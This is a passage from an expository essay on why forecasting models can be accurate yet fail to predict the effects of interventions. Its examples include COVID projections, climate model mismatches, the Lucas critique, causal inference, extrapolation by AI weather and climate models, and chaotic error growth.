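Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, express the problem as a sum. The gap between a projection and what happened is the model's error in the scenario it assumed, plus the difference between the outcome that scenario would really have produced and the one that occurred. Imagine that a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions if half the population takes a vaccine. The true figure at that uptake would have been 80,000, but only 40 per cent of people take it, and there are 100,000 admissions. The gap is

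(100,000 − 80,000) + (80,000 − 100,000) = 0.

The projection looks perfect, and the model was 25 per cent too high for the scenario that a health agency asked about.

Removing the difference between scenarios does not settle whether a model is right about the effect of an action. Howerton and Lessler show that two models can make the same error in the conditions that occurred and very different errors in the conditions planners had asked about. The 2023 evaluation acknowledged that a decision about an intervention depends on the contrast between scenarios with and without it, and that the evaluation had not tested this contrast. Yet two of the hub's rounds directly informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. That decision may well have been right, but the hub's record on weekly admissions and deaths did not test the contrast it depended on.

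Howerton and Lessler propose a way to estimate how a model's bias changes with the action. If vaccine uptake varied across many places, modellers can rerun the model for each place with its actual uptake, plot the errors against uptake, and use the plot to estimate the error at the uptake levels in the original scenarios. They tested this on a simulated epidemic in 50 locations, where they knew the truth. The method recovered the full spread of the model's errors in 14 of 20 comparisons. Evaluating only the most realistic scenarios, as the hub had done, gave biased results.

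The simulated test used favorable conditions, with perfect data and models that had nearly the right structure. The method also needs places that have tried the action to different degrees, so it is promising for vaccines but no use for stratospheric aerosol injection, which no place has tried.

### Where climate models seem to respond wrongly

Climate models reproduce global temperature better than other features of the climate. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce 27 observed features of the changing climate when they run with estimates of the real forcing. It lists 10 successes, seven partial successes where the models get the direction right but not the size, six discrepancies and four uncertain cases. Because the models had approximately the right inputs, errors in assumed emissions are less likely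 to explain the discrepancies.

The best-known mismatch between climate models and observations is in the tropical Pacific. Most models warm the eastern side more than the western side as greenhouse gases rise. Since 1979 the western side has warmed more, and part of the eastern side has even cooled. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend in the east–west temperature difference with 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as strong as the average of the observations they used, and only 20 had a trend as strong as the low end of the observations' uncertainty range.

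Chance is the obvious alternative explanation, since the Pacific varies a great deal from decade to decade. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, allowed for the possibility that models produce extreme natural swings too rarely. Even then, only about 5 per cent of simulations reproduced the observed trend, so they consider natural variability alone a very unlikely explanation.

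Many climate models simulate a band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator that does not exist in reality. Wills and DiNezio (2026), in *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models*, found that models with less of this fault produce warming patterns closer to the observed one. The false rainband is present with and without extra greenhouse gases, but it seems to alter the models' response to those gases, so its effect does not cancel when one simulation is subtracted from the other.

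The problem reaches beyond the Pacific because the pattern of sea temperatures there influences how much the whole planet warms, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* (2026).

Models simulate warming in the Southern Ocean, around Antarctica, but its surface has cooled slightly over most of the past four decades. Stanford University (2025) reports that its scientists trace most of the mismatch to meltwater from the ice sheets, which the models leave out, and to rainfall, which they underestimate. The missing meltwater counts as a wrong input if the model is meant to simulate only the ocean. It counts as a wrong response if the model is used to find out what greenhouse gases do to the ocean, because melting ice is part of how the Earth responds to those gases.

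Climate models also underestimate the growth in the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. In 2023 the imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre, twice what models estimated, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* (2026), which covers Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues' study of 15 models. Yukimoto suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds react when the air contains fewer aerosol particles. If so, their estimates would also be wrong for the effect of any measure that cleans the air, such as the recent limits on pollution from ships.

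### Is this a crisis?

Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens think climate models' failures at the regional scale might become a crisis for the field. Their 2025 paper "The other climate crisis" uses "crisis" as philosophers of science do, for the stage at which failures accumulate until scientists question a field's basic assumptions. Most climate models assume that large-scale conditions determine the average effect of small-scale processes such as clouds, and Shaw and Stevens argue that regional failures may show where that assumption is wrong. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, they do not think the failures weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the response of global temperature rests on well-understood physics and the models predicted it successfully.

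The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time*, thinks talk of a crisis may be premature. He points to Arctic sea ice, which models have simulated more accurately in successive rounds of an international project. In models from the early 2000s, September ice shrank by an average of 4.5 per cent per decade, compared with an observed 11 per cent up to 2024. The next generation averaged 8 per cent. The latest averages 11 per cent for the area of the ice, a slightly different measure, for which the observed figure is 13 per cent. The improvement came from many small changes to the models' physics, resolution and inputs. Schmidt says other mismatches may or may not shrink in the same way.

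Some apparent model failures were problems with the data. Researchers once thought that models had missed an increase in winter cold extremes in the northern hemisphere, but that increase came only from changes in the coverage of the observations. With those changes accounted for, both the models and the data show that cold extremes have declined. Simpson and colleagues add that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance.

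The sea-ice example is weaker than it looks. The developers of the latest models already knew how fast the ice had shrunk, so the better match is not an out-of-sample test. Simpson and colleagues also cite a study of the previous generation of models in which only the runs that warmed the whole planet too much lost ice fast enough.

The Pacific mismatch, by contrast, has lasted 27 years and has grown, as the climate scientist Richard Seager points out in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*. Shaw and Kang (2026) report in *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy* that regional discrepancies in general are still accumulating.

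It seems reasonable to trust these models on how much a cut in carbon dioxide would reduce global warming, but to be much more careful about their predictions of rainfall in a given country. Shaw points out that researchers have quantified the uncertainty in regional predictions but have "never calibrated" those estimates against observations.

### Excuses, and how to test them

Separating the sources of error is useful, but it also lets modellers explain away any failure. They can blame a missed projection on wrong inputs or, if the inputs were right, on bad luck. Without some check, they never have to attribute a failure to the model itself.

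In December 2021, SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, projected that COVID-19 deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if restrictions stayed the same. Restrictions did not change, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, point out that the upper figure implied about 60 deaths for every 100 hospital admissions. The actual ratio was 10, down from 16 in the previous wave.

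The assumed severity of the new variant, Omicron, was built into the projection the government received, though a defender could call it a wrong input and say that the model itself was fine. Data from South Africa already suggested that Omicron was milder, and Streicher and colleagues used such data at the time to estimate a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England.

Howerton and Lessler recommend settling this kind of dispute in advance. When modellers design the scenarios, they should write down which assumptions are inputs and which belong to the model, so that nobody can move an assumption between the lists after seeing the result.

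The modellers can then rerun the model with its original equations and parameters, replacing only the listed inputs with the observed values, and compare the new output with what happened. If most of the error disappears, the inputs caused it. If it remains and is too large to be due to chance, the response or the starting state is wrong. For Hansen's Scenario B, the arithmetic above suggests that a rerun with the real forcing would still have given roughly a fifth too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues did not rerun the old models. They used the ratio of warming to forcing, a shortcut that can fail, as Scenario C shows.

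SAGE could have done this with its earlier projections, for example by feeding in how much people had actually moved around. Streicher and colleagues write that it never did.

Reruns are open to abuse because the modellers now know the outcome and may be tempted to make other improvements. As one safeguard, Howerton and Lessler suggest building, before the outcome is known, a simple stand-in that gives the model's projection for any value of the inputs. Having an outside group keep a copy of the original code would serve the same purpose.

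*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes something close to this test. Its epidemic model, which uses language models to represent how people adapt their behaviour, was given the policies a government adopted in autumn 2020 but not later hospital admissions, and it made projections from 13 successive dates. It reproduced the main turning points of the wave, including the fall after the second national lockdown. However, the language model may have had information about the outcome, because its training data could have included text written after the wave.

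The paper acknowledges that the test covers only the policies the government chose. Even under those policies, the model tended to overstate the fall in admissions at the longest horizon, so it may also overestimate the lockdown's effect.

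## Why can a model that forecasts well fail when someone intervenes?

A model can forecast accurately for years and then be badly wrong the first time someone acts on it. This tends to happen because the action either breaks the pattern that made the forecasts accurate or pushes the system into conditions where nobody has tested the model.

Hotels raise their prices in the high season, when they are fuller, so a booking agency can predict fairly well from a hotel's published price how full it will be. A government that used the same model to plan a luxury tax on rooms would wrongly conclude that higher prices fill hotels. Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021) take this example from the economist Susan Athey in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*. They argue, much as Hernán and colleagues do for medical records, that a model fitted to data without any theory can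 reliably answer only questions like the agency's.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 patients, half are severely ill. The doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
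| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both severe and mild cases. Yet 25 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 16 per cent of untreated ones, because doctors give the drug mainly to people who were already likely to die.

An analyst whose data leave out severity would forecast a 25 per cent risk for treated patients and 16 per cent for untreated ones. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and would pass an out-of-sample test on next year's patients as long as the doctors kept prescribing the same way. But anyone who took the difference between them as the drug's effect would call the drug harmful. If the hospital then stopped using it, the analyst would expect deaths to fall from 20.5 per cent of all patients to 16 per cent, when in fact they would rise to 25 per cent.

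The intervention effect is the difference between treating everyone and treating no one:

treat everyone: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

treat no one: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

So the drug would cut deaths from 25 to 17.5 per cent. (It is a coincidence that 25 per cent is also the death rate among treated patients in the table.)

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, separates seeing from doing. Seeing that a patient takes the drug is evidence about the patient, because it suggests severe illness. Giving the drug to everyone, whatever their condition, is evidence of nothing about them. Pearl writes the two probabilities as P(death | drug) and P(death | do(drug)). In the example they average the same two risks with different weights:

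P(death | drug) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

The weights in the first line are the shares of severe and mild patients among people who take the drug, and the weights in the second line are the shares among all patients.

The second calculation is right only if the analyst has recorded severity and nothing else influences both who gets the drug and who dies. The records can't confirm that. Suppose that at another hospital the drug is harmful, raising everyone's risk of death from 16 to 25 per cent, and doctors give it out at random. Without a column for severity, that hospital's records would look the same as the first's. Sosa and Betancourt's argument about two worlds with identical data applies here. Pearl's former student Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022)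 that in almost every possible causal system, observed frequencies alone do not determine the effects of actions.

Forecast accuracy is also a poor guide to which variables a model should include. Adding severity would improve both the forecasts and the estimated effect of the drug. But suppose the drug works entirely by lowering blood pressure, and the analyst adds each patient's blood pressure a week after treatment. The forecasts would improve again, but the drug would seem to do nothing, because patients with the same blood pressure a week after treatment have the same risk whether or not they took the drug.

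Aboutaleb and colleagues use an example from the economist Charles Manski. A person and their reflection in a mirror always move together, and no number of observations shows which one causes the other to move. A model built only on that correlation would predict that smashing the mirror stops the person moving. To correct it, the analyst has to add some knowledge of optics, or smash a mirror and look. Randomized drug trials test an intervention directly, as smashing the mirror does. Because chance decides who gets the drug, severely ill patients are as likely to get it as mildly ill ones, so the observed association between drug and outcome matches the effect of giving the drug.

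### When people react to the policy

Patterns in an economy depend on everyone's habits, just as the pattern in the hospital depended on the doctors' habits, and a policy may itself change those habits. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In data from the 1950s and 1960s, years of higher inflation tended to be years of lower unemployment, which seemed to offer governments a trade. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose that

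unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. Employers hire more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own product. For years inflation has moved around 2 per cent, and people have come to expect 2. In years with 4 per cent inflation, unemployment is 4 per cent, and in years with none it is 6. An economist who fits a line to these figures will forecast unemployment well.

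The government then decides to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently. In the first year unemployment falls to 4 per cent, as the line predicts. Once people learn to expect 4 per cent inflation, the gap between actual and expected inflation shrinks to zero and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, so the country has more inflation and no extra jobs. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s. In 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent while consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent.

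Lucas concluded that a good forecasting record under an old policy was little evidence about a new one, because the equations that economists estimated described how people behaved under the policies of the time. He wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use these to work out how people would respond. The case for trusting the core equations of climate models rests on the same idea.

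The supposedly fixed parts of the model may change too. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez fitted a model of the kind Lucas had called for to American data, but allowed its "fixed" parameters to change over time. The parameters for how often firms change their prices drifted along with inflation. Firms were apparently responding to policy by changing how often they adjusted prices, which the model normally treats as constant.

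This weakens Lucas's remedy, but a model built on mechanisms still has an advantage over a fitted line, because its makers have to state what they are assuming will stay the same and other people can check it. The critique itself also has limits. It doesn't say how much behaviour will change, and a small change of policy within the usual range may hardly affect what people expect. It applies with most force to large and lasting changes of a kind that nobody has made before. (Economists have since checked some of their models against experiments, which a later section covers.)

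### Carrying an effect to a new setting

Sometimes researchers have measured an action's effect, but in a different place or at a different time. In papers including *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when that effect carries over, which they call *transportability*. They draw a diagram of what causes what, mark where the two settings may differ, and use it to determine whether and how the effect in the new setting can be calculated.

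In the simplest case the settings differ only in their mix of people, and the calculation is to reweight. Suppose a second hospital wants to use the drug, and only 20 per cent of its patients are severe. The drug cuts the risk by 10 percentage points for severe patients and by 5 for mild ones, so the effect there is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points,

compared with 7.5 in the first hospital. This is correct if the drug works equally well for severe patients in both places, and likewise for mild ones. The analyst must also have measured every characteristic that changes the drug's effect and differs between the hospitals. And every type of patient in the second hospital must have appeared in the first. If the second hospital treats children and the first never did, the formula has no number to put in for them.

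Predicting an intervention's future effect from its past effect is harder still, because nobody has yet observed the conditions in which it will be used. Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, give the example of COVID-19 restrictions. Researchers might estimate how many deaths a set of restrictions prevented in spring 2020. If a government imposes the same restrictions later in the epidemic, people may already be keeping their distance, or may have stopped following advice, and either would change the effect. An analyst therefore needs assumptions about how these conditions will change. Forastiere and colleagues point out that officials usually just assume the past effect will recur, and that simulations often ignore the possibility that an intervention itself changes people's later behaviour.

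The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that people often know enough to meet conditions like these. She and Jeremy Hardie argue in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that a trial shows an action worked where it was tested. The action will work elsewhere only if it plays the same causal role there and the other things it depends on are in place. They use class size as an example. In Tennessee in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned young pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes learned more. California began cutting class sizes statewide in 1996. It had to hire thousands of new teachers at once, many without full qualifications, and evaluators could not establish that the smaller classes had raised achievement.

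Pearl's side can answer that drawing a diagram at least forces people to write down their assumptions. That seems right, but someone had to think of the supply of teachers to include it, and the Tennessee trial was too small to show that it mattered. Anyone who moves from a small trial to a very large intervention has the same difficulty. When nobody has tried the action anywhere, there is no measured effect to carry over, so the estimate has to come from the model.

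### Outside the tested range

A model can get cause and effect right and still fail because the action takes the system somewhere new. Suppose a shop has charged £8, £10 and £12 for an item and sold 120, 100 and 80 of them. A straight line fits these sales exactly:

sales = 200 − 10 × price.

The same line with an extra term, 0.1 × (price − 8) × (price − 10) × (price − 12), fits equally well, because that term is zero at all three prices. Between £8 and £12 the two formulas never differ by more than about a third of an item, so no realistic amount of sales data from that range would distinguish them. At £20 the line predicts no sales and the other formula predicts 96. As Aboutaleb and colleagues explain, data from inside the range have no bearing on a fitted curve's shape outside it. The shopkeeper has to rely on theory, and here the belief that people buy less as the price goes up rules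 out the second formula.

Predictions based on good theory can also fail if the theory leaves something out. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction.

Bravo's designers were extrapolating. The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium as its fuel, whereas Bravo used a solid compound containing two forms of lithium. Their calculation included the reaction in which lithium-6 produces more fuel when a neutron hits it, but treated lithium-7 as practically inert. The very fast neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, which produced more fuel, and the extra fusion set off more fission in the bomb's uranium.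 Radioactive fallout reached the people of Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, as well as the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died in September 1954.

This was a structural error. Earlier tests would not have exposed it, because the missing reaction made no difference until someone used that fuel in those conditions. Someone assessing an untested intervention therefore has to consider which processes the action might trigger, as well as how accurate the model has been without them.

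### Weather models and unseen extremes

Machine-learned weather models are unusually useful for studying extrapolation because researchers can control exactly what data the models train on. These models contain few or no physics equations. Engineers train them to predict the next few hours from the current state, using a *reanalysis*, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. Gavin Schmidt argued in RealClimate's *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) that this works for weather because tomorrow nearly always resembles something in the past 45 years, whereas the climate of 2050 will not.

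Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every sample with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 or above), which was a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then ran all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

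The version trained without strong storms did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores. But it failed on Category 5 storms. Central pressure falls as a storm strengthens, and drops below about 970 hectopascals in a Category 5 storm. The model's forecasts barely went below 980, close to the lowest tropical value in its training data, 988. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in that data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The version with data removed at random performed about as well as the full one, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

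FourCastNet had some success with Category 5 storms in the western Pacific after training on strong storms only from elsewhere, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the full version. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were similar. Sun and colleagues say this is because heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts drive the other systems. If so, a model can extrapolate to a new place when the same process appears somewhere in its training data.

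Researchers began to dispute in 2026 whether this matters for everyday forecasting. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 where the weather at a place on land broke that place's record for the month in the training data, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than the leading physics-based forecast, but the physics-based forecast was the most accurate on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft cap on their predictions.

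Two teams replied in October. Both argued that the comparison was unfair, because the tested models are trained to minimise squared error and so forecast the average of the possible outcomes. That average is too low whenever an extreme happens. The physics-based forecast was a single simulated future, which can reach an extreme. The two teams compared *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that spread over the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9 to 16 per cent, though the AI ensembles still scored better on measures that also count false alarms.

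Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that the AI ensembles' advantage grew for heat as the records became more extreme, but shrank for wind. They also show that changing which reconstruction of the weather counts as the truth can reverse a ranking of models. That may be why Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often.

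The replies seem right that the earlier test did not show a general failure to extrapolate. But breaking a local record is a mild form of extrapolation. A temperature that is new for Hamburg in May is ordinary in Madrid, and the training data contain many examples of the process behind it. Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed the strong storms from the training data, is closer to the position of a government considering an unprecedented action.

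### Warmer seas

Climate questions take models further outside their training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on data from 1979 to 2014. Each model simulated the atmosphere from observed sea temperatures. Most matched the past climate more closely than a conventional model did, though the conventional model had not been fitted to the reanalysis used for the comparison.

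The organisers then asked for simulations with all the seas 2°C or 4°C warmer. Physics-based models agree that the air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and the land by more. A few of the AI models came fairly close to that pattern, including NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. Others simulated warming but without the extra warming over land, and three predicted that the land would cool. Nobody knows the true answer, so the results can only be compared with those of other models, but there is no obvious reason why warmer oceans would cool the continents.

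*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) found errors even without the extra warming. Between 1981 and 2014 the land warmed by 0.96°C. The physics-based models simulated 0.63 to 1.06°C of warming, while the AI models ranged from 0.28°C of cooling to 1.18°C of warming, even though the observed warming was in their training data. One AI model, cBottle, simulated a cycle in the winds high above the equator that had a correlation of 0.98 with the real one during the training years, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. Sea temperatures don't drive this cycle, so cBottle must have matched it earlier by fitting the training record, not by simulating the mechanism.

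Both of this section's failures occurred together in ACE, a climate emulator that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained to imitate a physics-based model. The physics-based model can simulate any conditions, so researchers can check ACE against it even where no observations exist. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that ACE was accurate for the recent past, when sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration rose together. Because the two always changed together in the training data, training could not separate their effects, just as the analyst's records could not separate the effect of the drug from that of the severity of the illness. When the researchers raised sea surface temperature by 4°C and left carbon dioxide unchanged, ACE wrongly predicted cooling over land.

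The researchers fixed this by running what amounts to a randomised trial inside the physics-based model. In nine new five-year simulations, the seas warmed steadily while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of its central value and four times that value. After training on data that included these runs, the new version of ACE predicted the effect of the 4°C warming with a typical error of 0.22°C.

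This success came partly because the new runs included seas up to 5°C warmer, so ACE no longer had to extrapolate. The method therefore depends on a trustworthy physics-based model to generate the runs, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that ACE inherits that model's errors. ACE also has no input for other influences on the climate, such as reflective particles, so it cannot estimate their effects.

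In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 336 machine-learned models of small-scale processes such as clouds, each on one season, and tested them on the other three. Errors grew with the difference between the seasons. On one task, predicting the radiation that reaches the ground, they also tried a simple physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers. It held up best when the season changed, but it was less accurate than all the machine-learned models in the season it was fitted to. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies fell in between on both counts. A decision-maker who picks the model with the best record may therefore be picking one that performs poorly when conditions change.

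*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) notes that most physics-based models explicitly conserve mass and, to a lesser degree, energy, but little else. These conservation laws do not usefully limit how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, which depends on clouds and other feedbacks. The paper lists "what if" questions as an unclear use of machine-learned models, because they lie so far outside the data that answering them may require physics at a fundamental level.

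## How do a model's errors grow over long periods?

The models in the last section mostly failed because conditions had changed. A model can also go wrong in unchanged conditions when it runs for a long time. It calculates each step from its own result for the previous step, so an error in one year's result carries into the next.

### Errors that fade, add up or multiply

Let e(t) be the model's error after t steps. A simple description of how it grows is

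e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b,

where b is the new error that the model adds at each step, and a is the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks. If b is 1 and the model starts with no error, the totals are:

| | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| a = 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| a = 1.1 | 16 | 164 | about 138,000 |

With a = 0.9 the error levels off at b ÷ (1 − a) = 10, because by then each step removes as much error as it adds. For example, if a model slightly overstates a heater's output, the simulated house gets too warm, but a warmer house also loses heat faster, so the error stops growing. With a = 1 nothing removes the error, as when a model simulates the water level in a sealed tank. With a = 1.1 existing error produces more error at each step. In a growing epidemic, for example, each extra case in the model causes more extra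 cases.

A modeller can reduce b by improving the model, but a depends mostly on the system being modelled. Halving b halves every error in the table, but when a is 1.1 the error still reaches 164, about seven steps later than before.

The figures in the table are for new errors that all point the same way. If the new errors are random, with a typical size of 1 and an equal chance of being too high or too low, they partly cancel. After 30 steps the typical error is about 2.3 for a = 0.9, 5.5 for a = 1 and 38 for a = 1.1. A small error that always points the same way can therefore produce a larger total error over a long period than larger random ones.

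A model can pass a five-year test and still be unfit for a thirty-year projection, because an error in its growth rate is easy to miss at first. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and a model assumes 4. After one year the model is only 1 per cent too high, and after five years about 5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a few bad years. After 30 years the true economy is 1.03^30 = 2.43 times its original size and the simulated one is 1.04^30 = 3.24 times, which is about a third too large.

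An error like this may cancel if the question is about an action's percentage effect, as it did in the earlier vaccine example. But it won't cancel if the action changes the growth rate, because an error in the predicted change would compound too.

### Lorenz and the limit on weather forecasts

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather, starting from the middle with numbers he typed in from an earlier printout. The computer calculated to six decimal places but had printed only three, so a number like 0.506127 became 0.506, as *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology* recounts. Lorenz later recalled that the difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, until all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

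The arithmetic is consistent with this. Rounding 0.506127 to 0.506 is an error of about one part in 4,000, and 12 doublings multiply an error by 4,096. At four days per doubling, the error grows about as large as the number itself in 48 days. In the formula, b was zero because both runs used the same equations, and a was large enough to double the error every four days. Systems that amplify tiny differences in this way are called *chaotic*, and their sensitivity is popularly called the butterfly effect.

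In the real atmosphere, small errors double roughly every two days. Even with perfect equations, a forecast that started with temperatures wrong by 0.1°C would be wrong by about 13°C after two weeks if the doubling continued. In practice the errors stop growing earlier, when the forecast is no better than the weather of a randomly chosen day from the same season.

If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements ten times more accurate extends a weather forecast by only about three doublings, or just under a week. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gain is smaller still, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds double much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in the measurements then adds less time than the one before. If the first improvement added two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on,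 the total gain would never exceed four days. Estimates usually put the limit for forecasts of day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

Forecasters allow for this by running an ensemble from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain, they forecast a 30 per cent chance of it. Ecologists can measure how far ahead a forecast remains useful, which they call its forecast horizon. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* treats one simulation as the truth and another, with a different starting state, structure or parameter values, as the forecast. The correlation between the two, calculated over a moving time window, shows how quickly the forecast gets worse. Users need different levels of accuracy, so the same model can have one horizon for a farmer and another for an insurer.

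### Why anyone can project the climate of 2060

Weather forecasts fail after two weeks, but climate can still be projected to the middle of the century. A climate projection estimates the range of weather that can occur, which depends largely on outside influences such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on 15 January five years from now, because chaos determines the weather on a given day. But it is safe to predict that January will be colder than July, because the tilt of the Earth changes how much sunlight Chicago gets.

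Natural swings in global temperature also do not build up the way errors in a weather forecast do. A warmer planet sends more heat to space, which tends to pull the temperature back, so a is below 1 for these swings. Axelsen, in *The chaos of confusing the concepts*, compares the weather to an animal that runs free and the climate to one on a leash. The warming from greenhouse gases does build up, because the forcing keeps increasing. Natural swings move a decade's average temperature by something like 0.1°C, while the forced warming is now at least 0.2°C per decade. The swings are larger than the forced warming over three years but much smaller over 30.

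This works only where forced changes are larger than natural swings. For rainfall in one region, the swings can be large and the forced change small, so it may take several decades to stand out.

### Which uncertainty matters when

Natural variability, the model's response and the emissions scenario all add to the uncertainty of a climate projection, and how much each adds depends on how far ahead the projection goes. If the three are independent, the total variance is the sum of their variances (the squares of their typical sizes).

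| Years ahead | Natural variability | Model response | Scenario | Largest share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | Natural variability, 96% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Model response, 47% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Scenario, 79% |

In climate projections, the uncertainty from natural variability stays the same size throughout. Differences between models grow as the climate warms, because a model that is too sensitive by a fifth makes a bigger error when there is more warming. The choice of emissions scenario hardly matters at first, since the climate takes time to respond to a change in emissions, but it later becomes the largest source of uncertainty.

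The British climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton did the real calculation in 2009 and found the same order for global temperature. In 2011 they repeated the calculation for regional rainfall. Natural variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere for the first decade, and in many regions until the third decade, after which differences between models were the largest. The choice of emissions scenario hardly mattered except near the poles at the end of the century, so knowing future emissions exactly would have done little to help a government predict its rainfall. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, suggests that this kind of analysis could help show how soon errors in the models' structure start to matter.

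Hawkins and Sutton had to estimate natural variability from a few runs of each model. In 2020 Flavio Lehner and colleagues checked their method using seven models, each run many times from different starting states. The method worked well for global averages, where its potential bias was under 20 per cent, but the potential bias reached 50 per cent for quantities such as rainfall in the Sahel. They also found that models in the newest generation often disagreed with each other more than those in the previous generation.

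All these studies use disagreement between models as a stand-in for model error, so they miss any error the models share, such as the false band of Pacific rain described earlier.

The model's response is the most important source of error when predicting the effect of an action, as explained in the section on bias. It is also the source that grows with the size of the change. Running the model more times averages out natural variability but cannot reduce this error.

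### A slightly wrong equation

An ensemble allows for an uncertain starting state, but its probabilities are calculated as if the model's equations were right. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) shows what can happen if the equations are slightly wrong.

Their example is an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let p = r × (1 − r). The forecaster in the story thinks that next week's r will be 4p. The truth, after some rearranging, is

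next r = 3.92p + 0.32p².

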